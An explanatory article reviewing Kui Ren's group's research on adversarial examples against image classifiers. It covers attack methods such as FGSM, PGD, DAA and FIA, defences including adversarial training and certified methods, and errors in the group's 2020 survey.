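# Kui Ren's research on adversarial attacks and defences in deep learning

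## What are adversarial examples, and who is in Kui Ren's group?

Kui Ren is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, who works on data security and AI security. He has published attacks on deep learning models, defences against them, and a survey of both, with various co-authors. Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers that learn from examples to perform tasks such as labelling images or transcribing speech.

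All of this work concerns a weakness in these models called adversarial examples. These are images changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the change can make a model label them wrongly with high confidence. In the best-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda led the image classifier GoogLeNet to label it a gibbon. Physical objects can also fool a model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020), describes an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed spectacle frames with a computed pattern, and a face-recognition network mistook the wearers for other people.

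### The definition and the three distances

Take a classifier f, an input x whose correct label is y, and a small number ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. An input x′ is an adversarial example of x when two conditions hold together:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

D measures the distance between the two inputs. If the model labelled x correctly, the second condition means that the label has changed. No formula defines which changes a person would notice, so the first condition uses distance instead. Researchers pick a small ε and assume that any input within that distance of x looks the same to a person. Some of the budgets below are large enough to make that assumption doubtful.

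Most papers measure distance with the Lp family. Write δ for the difference x′ − x, with one entry per pixel. Then

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p)

The L0 distance counts how many entries changed, however large each change was. (It is a limiting case, since the Lp formula is undefined at p = 0.) The L2 distance is straight-line distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single entry, so a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than 0.1. Ren and colleagues call L-infinity the most popular choice, and most of the group's experiments on images use it. Lp distances don't suit discrete data well, so attackers count something else, such as the number of points they delete from a 3D scan.

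*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) uses typical budgets. On pixels that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it allows changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 8/255 (about 0.03) on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and 2/255 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. A change of 0.3 is easy to see, so it shouldn't be called "imperceptible", but the field accepts the figure because people can still read the digit.

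### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, then assigns one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. For one example, the total is 0.6.

If every input now moves by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, each move lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 moves lower the score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. This flips the label, although no input moved by more than 0.1.

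Random noise of the same size would do almost no harm. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the moves would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). This is why a model can cope with blurry or grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker. The attack also grows stronger with more inputs. With ten inputs and the same weights, it would shift the score by only 0.01, but an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

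For the same classifier, the size of the change an attacker needs depends on how distance is measured. Under L-infinity, the attacker needs a budget just above 0.6 / 10 = 0.06, where 10 is the sum of the absolute weights. That change has an L2 length of about 1.9. An attacker working under L0 might instead change only a few inputs by a full 1.0 each, if they have room to move that far. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so 61 are enough. This attack changes about 6% of the inputs but far exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without a stated distance and budget.

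### FGSM and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, so an attacker cannot read the right direction directly from the weights and uses the gradient of the loss instead. Let L(x, y; θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ, which grows as the model's output for input x moves away from the label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss.

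The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step in that direction:

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ)) )

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so nearly every pixel moves by the full budget. The clip function then moves any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range. On the linear classifier above, FGSM produces exactly the attack worked out by hand. The survey correctly credits FGSM to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The group's 2018 paper had credited it to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose earlier work reported the weakness that FGSM exploits and used a slower attack.

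As written, FGSM is an untargeted attack: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, say t, and steps so as to lower the loss for t:

x′ = clip( x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t; θ)) )

Targeted and untargeted attacks have the same aim when a classifier has only two classes. When it has a thousand, as in ImageNet, making it label a picture of a panda as a school bus is usually much harder than making it choose any label other than panda.

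FGSM's weakness is that it trusts a gradient measured at x to hold all the way out to the edge of the budget. In a network the loss surface bends, and the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the gradient afresh at each:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π( x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y; θ)) )

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε, and Π is a projection that moves the result back whenever it falls outside the budget or the valid pixel range. For L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers often run the procedure several times from random points inside the budget and keep the best result. On the linear classifier, none of this improves the attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

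PGD searches for an approximation to the x′ within ε of x that makes the loss largest. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT ran it from 100,000 random starting points and found many different local maxima, nearly all with similar loss values. They therefore proposed, without proof, that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack that relies on gradients alone should do much better. PGD treats each image separately, and Zheng and colleagues built their own attack to improve on it.

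### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Whether an attacker has the weights depends on the threat model, and Ren and colleagues distinguish three.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can run PGD on it directly. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. This attacker usually trains a stand-in with the same architecture, creates adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the target model. A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, but can send inputs to the model, see its predictions, and use these pairs to train a stand-in with a different architecture. Many black-box attackers skip the queries and use a publicly available model as the stand-in.

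The stand-in is called the source model, and the model under attack is the target model. The method works because of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool another. Transfer can be strong. The survey cites work on universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to almost any image, in which patterns computed on one network (a VGG) fooled other networks on more than 53% of images. Ren and colleagues write that black-box attacks "can always compromise" an ordinary undefended model, but "always" is too strong because transfer rates vary a good deal with the pair of models and whether the attack is targeted. In much of its later work on attacks, the group tries to raise those rates.

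### Adversarial training, and how defences mislead

The most direct defence is to train the model on the attacks. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over the training data, of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(x′, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, usually tackled with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The trainer takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current model, updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples, and repeats with the next batch. This takes a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps per batch add roughly ten passes through the network to every update.

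The inner problem has an exact solution for the linear classifier. An attacker can cut the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The model therefore stays right on an input only if the score started above 1.0. Adversarial training pushes towards weights that keep scores high while keeping the sum of their absolute values small. No such formula exists for a deep network, so the quality of the defence depends on how well PGD, or another method, solves the inner problem.

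To make adversarial training practical on ImageNet, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues used a single-step attack, which takes less computation than PGD. As Zheng and colleagues recount, the resulting model was vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues then showed that black-box attackers could fool it too.

Tramèr's group traced the failure to gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker (flat, noisy or pointing the wrong way) without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the defence looks strong. An attacker who uses gradients from another, undefended model may still succeed, so a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one is a good warning sign of gradient masking.

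The remedy is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. For example, if the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. Defences have a poor record under such tests. Ren and colleagues report that adaptive white-box attacks compromised seven of nine heuristic defences (defences without a mathematical guarantee) from a leading 2018 conference. Zheng and colleagues noted in the same year that PGD adversarial training was the only empirical white-box defence from two major 2018 conferences that nobody had yet attacked further. Any defence, including the group's own, therefore deserves suspicion if it has been tested only against off-the-shelf attacks.

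### Ren and his co-authors

Ren came to adversarial examples from other parts of computer security. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a fellow in 2016 for "contributions to security and privacy in cloud computing and wireless networks" (Welch, 2016, *Ren named IEEE fellow*). He was then an associate professor at the State University of New York (SUNY) at Buffalo. He later became SUNY Empire Innovation Professor in computer science and engineering there, according to the university's *Kui Ren* page.

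He has been a Qiushi Chair Professor at Zhejiang University since 2018. In July 2026 he became a vice-president of Hangzhou Dianzi University, in charge of its daily administration, according to 新浪科技's *计算机专家任奎任杭州电子科技大学副校长* (2026), a notice on the news portal Sina. On 29 July Zhejiang University replaced him as dean of its computer science college and ended his deanship of its cyber security school, though older biographies still call him dean. He said at the handover that he would stay on as a professor in the college, as the science news site 科学网's *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026) reported.

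"Ren's group" here loosely means the people who wrote these papers with him, in Buffalo, Hangzhou and elsewhere, and does not imply that the ideas are mainly his. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, and a senior professor often comes last. Tianhang Zheng is the first author of the 2018 attack paper, followed by Changyou Chen and then Ren. All three gave Buffalo as their address, and Ren also gave Zhejiang. Ren is the first author of the 2020 survey, followed by Zheng, Zhan Qin and Xue Liu. Qin is also a contact for the cyber security research centre that Ren heads at Zhejiang, according to the centre's information sheet (浙江大学, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*). Zhibo Wang led several of the later papers.

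## What did the 2020 survey classify and argue?

The survey that Ren wrote with Zheng, Qin and Liu appeared in the journal *Engineering* and covers work up to 2019. Most of it is a catalogue of attacks and defences. It argues throughout that attackers were winning and that the only defence that had withstood serious testing required too much computation for everyday use.

### How the survey sorts attacks

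Ren and colleagues list fourteen kinds of attack on image classifiers but say little about how they relate. Most belong to one of two groups. FGSM, PGD and similar attacks limit the size of the change to an image and search within that limit for the change that raises the loss most. Attacks in the second group search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

The oldest attack in the second group is L-BFGS, which takes its name from the optimisation routine it uses. The attacker wants the smallest δ that makes the model give x + δ a chosen wrong label t. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so the attacker minimises a sum instead:

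c · ‖δ‖p + L(x + δ, t; θ)

The number c sets how heavily a large change is penalised, and the attacker tries several values and keeps the best result. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner improved on this by replacing the loss with a function that is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs t, and by writing each pixel as ½(tanh κ + 1), which stays in the valid range from 0 to 1 for any κ. Their attacks fooled undefended models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet every time, and also broke defensive distillation, an early defence that had stopped L-BFGS.

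DeepFool treats the model as linear near x, steps to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On the earlier linear classifier, it needs only one step, whose L2 length is the 1.9 already found. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack ranks pixels by how strongly each affects the outputs and changes only the top few, which keeps the L0 distance small. The elastic-net attack, EAD, penalises both L1 and L2 distance.

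Later attacks in the survey's list don't rely on a small change tailored to each image. Universal perturbations work on many images at once. Adversarial patches confine the change to one region, such as a pair of spectacle frames. Generative networks can learn to produce adversarial examples, including "unrestricted" ones that aren't close to any real image. The Trojan patch doesn't belong in the list, because the attacker retrains the model so that it gives wrong outputs whenever the patch appears. Under the survey's own definition of an adversarial example, the attacker can change only the input.

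Attacks on physical objects face two extra problems. Blur, noise and JPEG compression can undo more than 80% of digital perturbations, and an attacker can alter a road sign but not its background. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues restricted their perturbations to the sign and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. Their signs fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time.

A separate part of the survey covers other tasks, where attacks use mostly the same methods but differ in the details. In semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the attacker has to change many predictions at once. In 3D recognition, the attacker can shift or delete the points of a scan, and the group developed the deletion attack itself. Carlini and Wagner's altered audio fooled a speech recogniser when fed in as a file but not when played through a loudspeaker. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma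 solved this problem by simulating the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone during the attack. For text, an attack called TextBugger finds the words that matter most to a classifier and misspells or replaces them. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act by trial and reward, attackers alter what the agent sees. One attack does this only at a few well-chosen moments, and another steers the agent step by step towards a state the attacker has picked.

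### How it sorts defences

Ren and colleagues divide defences mainly into heuristic ones, supported only by experiments, and certified ones, supported by a proof. They discuss three large heuristic families, which are adversarial training (described above), randomization and denoising. Randomization randomly changes the input or the network to try to turn an adversarial perturbation into harmless noise. Denoising tries to remove the perturbation from the image or from the features the network computes from it. The survey also covers smaller groups of defences, including consistency checks. For example, the transcript of one part of an altered recording often doesn't match the transcript of the whole, and a detector based on this caught more than 90% of adversarial audio.

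The scheme misleadingly lists PixelDP, a defence by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, under randomization, although PixelDP comes with a certificate. It adds noise inside the network, and its guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one input can affect a random output. Suppose the noise ensures that no change within the budget can multiply or divide any label's probability by more than 1.5. If the model gives "panda" 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1, an attacker can lower "panda" to no less than 0.53 and raise the runner-up to no more than 0.15, so the label cannot change. The survey lists a second noise method with a similar proof under randomization too. A reader going only by the headings could conclude that adding noise is always a heuristic, and would miss the branch of certified defence that became randomized smoothing.

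### The broken defences of 2018

The main evidence against heuristic defences comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They tested every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. According to their slides, these were nine of the conference's 13 defence papers. Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the other in part.

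| Defence | What it does | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
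| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples from an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

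The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was 0.031 under L-infinity, except for cascade training, where it was 0.015. Three of the broken defences (thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend) also had versions combined with adversarial training, and the table gives the results without it.

Athalye and colleagues bypassed each of the three kinds of masking with a different method. The same three kinds now appear in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

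The first kind is a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward direction but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. If the defence only cleans the image up a little, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can leave the step out when computing the gradient. The result is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80% in its original tests but 30% under this attack, well below adversarial training alone. There was already a warning sign in that examples made on a different model had cut the score to 67%, so a black-box attack was doing better than the white-box attack in the original tests.

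Randomness is the second kind. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, a gradient measured for one draw of t may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Averaging the gradient over random draws cancels the part that depends on the draw and keeps the part that all draws share. Ten draws per step were enough against activation pruning. The inventors of random resizing had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging reduced that to zero. The method came from work on physical objects, where the random transformations represent camera angles and lighting, and Ren and colleagues also describe it in that context.

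The third kind arises when a defence runs a long optimisation loop on the image, causing gradients passed back through the loop to vanish or explode. The attacker writes the image as a function of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and searches over that variable instead.

Athalye and colleagues examined only nine papers, though they didn't pick the easy ones, and the survey adds failures from elsewhere. Adaptive attacks also beat feature squeezing (which reduces colour depth and blurs the image), the autoencoder defence MagNet, and a denoiser that had won a 2017 defence contest. Even adversarial logit pairing failed, a form of adversarial training that pushes a model to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. It was reported to reach 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but Logan Engstrom and colleagues retested it and found 0.6%.

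Ren and colleagues limit the claim to white-box attackers and note that several of these defences did well when the attacker couldn't see the model. Even this may overstate the defences' robustness. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested the 2017 winner against the five best attacks from the same contest and found that it classified only 0.04% of images correctly under all five.

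### What adversarial training cost

PGD adversarial training was the exception. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed, and the winner of a 2018 defence contest relied on it. The winner also used denoising blocks, but Ren and colleagues point out that these added only about three percentage points. Xie and colleagues report 52.5% accuracy without the blocks and 55.7% with them, under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16/256. Ren and colleagues' point is sound, because most of the robustness came from adversarial training even though the paper presented the blocks as its main contribution.

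The survey does not mention that the 50% figures come from targeted attacks, for which Xie and colleagues picked the wrong label at random from ImageNet's thousand classes. Untargeted attacks are easier, so accuracy against them would be lower.

Ren and colleagues write that the contest winner took 52 hours to train on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. That figure actually belongs to the plain ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues used as a baseline; the winner was a different network with denoising blocks throughout. The figure still roughly indicates how much computation such training takes. The baseline needed about 6,700 processor-hours, mainly because each update of the weights had to wait for 30 steps of PGD. A much smaller network for CIFAR-10 needed about three days on a single processor.

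Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The ResNet-152 labelled 78.91% of them correctly after ordinary training, but only 62.32% after adversarial training. For most uses, losing about a fifth of the correct answers is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of electricity.

A model trained against L-infinity attacks was still vulnerable to EAD and to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which measure the change to the input differently.

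### Where certified defences stood

A certified defence has to account for every attack within the budget, so it works with the whole set of outputs that an attacker could reach. For a deep network that set has a complicated shape, so the usual method is to enclose it in a larger, simpler one. If the larger shape lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, no attack within the budget can succeed.

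Interval analysis can produce bounds that are wider than the true range. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network copies it into two neurons and then subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval analysis gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it tracks only the range of each neuron, not the fact that the two are equal. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

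The survey reports that Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues certified a two-layer network on MNIST, proving that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could push its error above 35%. Eric Wong and colleagues certified deeper networks, with a certified error of 3.1% on MNIST at the same budget and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. The MNIST figure is good, but these budgets are only a third of the usual size for MNIST and a quarter of the usual size for CIFAR-10. None of these methods worked at the scale of ImageNet.

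### Why defence is harder than attack

Ren and colleagues argue that the imbalance exists because an attack needs to work against only one kind of defence, while a defence has to withstand every attack its threat model allows. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point two years earlier. An adaptive attacker also has the advantage of designing the attack after the defender has fixed the defence.

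This argument is convincing for white-box attackers but weaker when the attacker can only send queries, because the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient from a model's answers grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and an attacker who tested each separately would need at least that many queries for a single gradient. The argument ignores the advantage this gives a defender who can limit or watch queries, though an attacker can get round that defence by transferring attacks from a stand-in model.

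### Three unresolved challenges

Early researchers blamed adversarial examples on the design and training of neural networks, which suggested that a better design would fix the problem. Ren and colleagues thought the failed defences counted against this view and leaned towards two newer explanations, the geometry of high-dimensional data and a shortage of training data.

The linear classifier from earlier illustrates the geometric explanation. An aimed change shifts its output more than random noise of the same size does, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved a related result for data on two concentric spheres: if a classifier gets even a small fixed share of points wrong, a typical point lies close to an error, at a distance that shrinks with the square root of the dimension. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed that in a simple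 model of data, learning to be robust takes far more examples than learning to be accurate. These proofs are about artificial data, though, which is distributed differently from photographs.

In *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) report that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. They list four candidate explanations: that the examples lie in improbable regions which random sampling rarely reaches, that networks behave too linearly, that the examples lie off the surface where natural data sits, and that this surface has an awkward shape. All four date from before Ren's survey. Neither survey discusses a well-known fifth explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. They argue that models learn patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people, and that an attacker alters those patterns. They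 trained a model only on adversarial images with labels that looked wrong to people, and it still did well on ordinary photographs, which is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless.

Ren and colleagues argue that no single model could resist attacks under all the usual distance measures. They cite the attacks that succeed against L-infinity training, and a proof by Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that the best decision boundaries for L2 and L-infinity differ on concentric spheres.

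Two points are enough to show how such a conflict arises. Suppose one image is at (0, 0) and an image with a different label is at (3, 1). Their L2 distance is about 3.16, so a classifier could protect each within a radius of 1.58. Their L-infinity distance is 3, so it could protect each within a radius of 1.5. The point (1.55, 0) is within 1.58 of the first image under L2 and within 1.5 of the second under L-infinity, so a classifier offering both protections would have to give it both labels.

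The conflict disappears with slightly smaller budgets. The proof therefore rules out a boundary that is best for every distance, but not one that is good for all of them. The survey includes evidence for this milder reading in its description of ABS, a model that resisted L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks on MNIST and did only slightly worse than PGD training under L-infinity.

Two 2019 papers that the survey doesn't cite are consistent with this trade-off. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of change necessarily reduces robustness to another. Pratyush Maini and colleagues then trained a single CIFAR-10 model against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and it kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three. The flat "no" was therefore too strong, since a model can be partially robust to several distances.

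A defence that was both effective and efficient remained an open problem in 2020. Adversarial training worked but was slow. Most randomization and denoising defences took seconds to set up but gave little protection against a white-box attacker. Certified methods fell short in both effectiveness and efficiency. Xu and colleagues still listed computing requirements and scale among the open problems in 2025.

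### Errors and reception

The survey is a reliable guide to the main argument but less reliable on details. Ren and colleagues call the distributionally adversarial attack, which Zheng and Ren devised with Changyou Chen, the "currently strongest" L-infinity attack, but elsewhere in the paper they say it ranked second on the public leaderboard for attacks on Madry's models. The first description deserves less weight because Zheng and Ren, two of the survey's four authors, were rating their own work.

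The same passage wrongly expands the "KL" in "KL divergence", a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as "Kraft–McMillan", the name of an inequality in coding theory. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler. The error may have arisen during translation or editing, because the journal's Chinese version has only the letters KL.

Other mistakes matter more to readers who follow up the evidence. Both versions state that eight of the nine ICLR defences had masked gradients, but Athalye and colleagues counted seven. The English text credits two papers to "Liao and Wagner" and "Raghunathan and Kolter", although neither Wagner nor Kolter was an author. It also cites a paper on machine translation for its remark about a "false sense of security".

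The survey's influence is hard to measure. The journal's page records 12,480 accesses but 0 citations, and the citation count is certainly wrong. Mathpix's *Adversarial attacks in deep learning*, a copy of a 2021 review, cites the survey as evidence of how much research has gone into defences, and attributes the difficulty of building them to poor understanding of the cause. Xu and colleagues compare six earlier surveys, but Ren's is not among them or in their reference list. They complain that each survey in this field uses a different classification. For example, Ren and colleagues group feature denoising with methods that clean up images, while Xu and colleagues treat it as a way of designing networks.

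## How do the group's attacks work, and how strong are they?

The group's first attack on image classifiers, from 2018, is a variant of PGD that needs the model's weights, and it beat PGD by very little. The group's later image attacks don't need the weights and instead rely on transfer from another model. They beat competing attacks by more, but failed badly against some targets.

### The distributionally adversarial attack

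Zheng and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy on a whole data set should choose the altered images together, not one at a time as in PGD. Their distributionally adversarial attack, DAA, looks for a distribution of altered images, μ, that stays within the budget and makes this quantity as large as possible:

E(μ) = average loss over μ + c · KL(μ ‖ p)

Here p is the distribution of the original data, the KL divergence measures how far μ has moved from it, and c sets the weight of the KL term. Zheng and colleagues added this term because earlier research had found adversarial examples mostly where real data is rare.

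Nobody can compute with an unknown distribution directly, so DAA represents μ by a batch of M test images, usually 100 to 200, and moves them all at once. Each step is a PGD step with an extra term in the gradient, which becomes:

gᵢ = ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

The kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / h) equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. The first part of the sum adds the loss gradients of similar images. The second part, where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ, pushes similar images apart. From time to time the attacker reshuffles the images into new batches. If c is zero, the extra term vanishes and DAA is exactly PGD. A batch of one also gives PGD, because the extra term then only rescales the image's own gradient, and the update uses only the gradient's sign.

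The extra term is usually small. Zheng and colleagues set h so that two images at the median distance have a kernel value of 1/M. In a batch of 200 with c near 1, 199 neighbours at that distance would together have about half a percent of the weight of the image's own gradient. The neighbours can therefore change a pixel's direction mainly where the image's own gradient is close to zero or a neighbour's is far larger.

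The theory behind the formula has two weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues chose a convex E so that the problem would have a single solution, but convexity helps with this when minimising, and DAA maximises. Increasing the KL divergence also favours concentrating μ in a few places, whereas the last part of the update spreads the images out. DAA is therefore best treated as a heuristic and judged by its results.

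The table shows each model's accuracy after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. All the models had undergone PGD adversarial training. The MNIST model is the "secret" one from a public challenge run by Madry's lab. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

| Data | Budget | PGD | PGD with momentum | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.49% | 89.29% | 88.79% |
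| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 68.54% | 69.72% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.09% | 45.86% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14.59% | 17.73% | 14.43% |

Momentum is an addition to iterative attacks that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients, v, and steps in the direction of its sign:

vₖ₊₁ = m · vₖ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The number m sets how much of the running total of past gradients the attack keeps at each step. This total steadies the attack's direction and helps it get past poor local maxima. An attack with momentum won the 2017 contest, where attackers couldn't see the models. When attackers had full access to the model, it did worse than plain PGD on every dataset except MNIST.

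DAA's lead over PGD on MNIST is 0.7 percentage points, or 70 of the 10,000 test images, when each attack gets 50 random starts. In a single run the gap was about two points (roughly 90.5% against 92.5%), so more starts can close most of the gap for PGD. The clearest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, at nearly three points after ten starts.

The table reports a single run on CIFAR-10, in which DAA's lead over PGD at 8/255 is 0.11 points, or 11 images. The lead disappeared with a different loss function, where DAA reduced the model's accuracy to 46.30% and PGD reduced it to 46.27%. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that the CIFAR-10 data is too complex and sparse for a batch of test images to represent its distribution well. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by varying the batch size.

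DAA with ten random starts reduced the accuracy of the lab's secret CIFAR-10 model to 44.71%, which put it first on the leaderboard at the time. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that became a standard test. It reduced the accuracy of Madry's CIFAR-10 model to about 44%, and DAA and PGD had both already come within about one percentage point of that figure.

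The paper's most dramatic result is on ImageNet, where DAA cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 16.43% with a budget of only 2/255. The paper compares this with a single-step attack, which left accuracy at about 70%. It gives no PGD figure for this test, so the result shows the value of taking many steps but not of the kernel term.

### Attacking the features that models share

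An attacker without the target model's weights can make adversarial examples on a source model, but these often exploit quirks of that model and fail on the target. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid this by attacking the features that any good model of the task should need. For a picture of a dog, these might include the shape of the head but not a patch of background texture, which might matter only to some networks.

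Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) uses a middle layer of the source model, whose output for an image x is a stack of feature maps, f(x). The attacker makes 30 copies of the image and blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each. For every copy, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's score for the correct label with respect to the feature maps, which shows how strongly each feature supports that label. The attacker then adds up the 30 gradients and scales the total to length one to get a set of weights, Δ.

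For example, one feature might have gradients of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 in three of the copies, while another has 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1. The second feature looks slightly more important on the first copy alone. But the first feature's average gradient across the three copies is 0.8 and the second's is 0.07, so the attack concentrates on the first feature.

The attacker then changes the image, within the budget, to make this sum as small as possible:

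Σ Δ ⊙ f(x′)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Minimising the sum weakens the features that support the correct label and strengthens those that count against it. Wang and colleagues do this in ten steps with momentum. FIA averages once, on the original image, and then keeps the weights fixed, whereas the attacks that broke randomised defences repeat their averaging at every step.

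Masking can show only that a feature is stable within the source model, and it is a further assumption that other models rely on the same feature. Wang and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that models also learn faint "noisy" patterns, which differ from model to model, and they cite a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that such patterns exist. But Ilyas and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion about transfer, that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn the same faint patterns. FIA's success doesn't show which view is right, because the attack could be disturbing both the stable features and the faint patterns.

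Wang and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 images from the 2017 contest with a budget of 16/255, eight times what DAA had used on ImageNet. They made the examples on four source models and tried them on seven ordinary models and five adversarially trained ones. The strongest rival attacks combined several existing techniques, such as randomly resizing the image at each step or spreading the noise over patches of pixels. The table shows some of FIA's success rates alongside those of the best rival for each pair of source and target models.

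| Source model | Target model | FIA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 95.7% | 89.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v4 | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 70.8% | 49.9% |

"Ensemble-trained" means that the defender trained the model on adversarial examples made on several other models as well as its own.

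Against ordinary models, FIA beat the best rival in 23 of the 24 pairs of different source and target models, by 6.4 points on average. Against adversarially trained models, it lost in 7 of 20 pairs, all with ensemble-trained targets. Combining FIA with rival techniques often helped. Against the hardest defence, the combination raised the success rate of attacks crafted on Inception-v3 from 23.5% to 50.9%, but lowered the rate for those crafted on VGG-16 from 70.8% to 67.0%.

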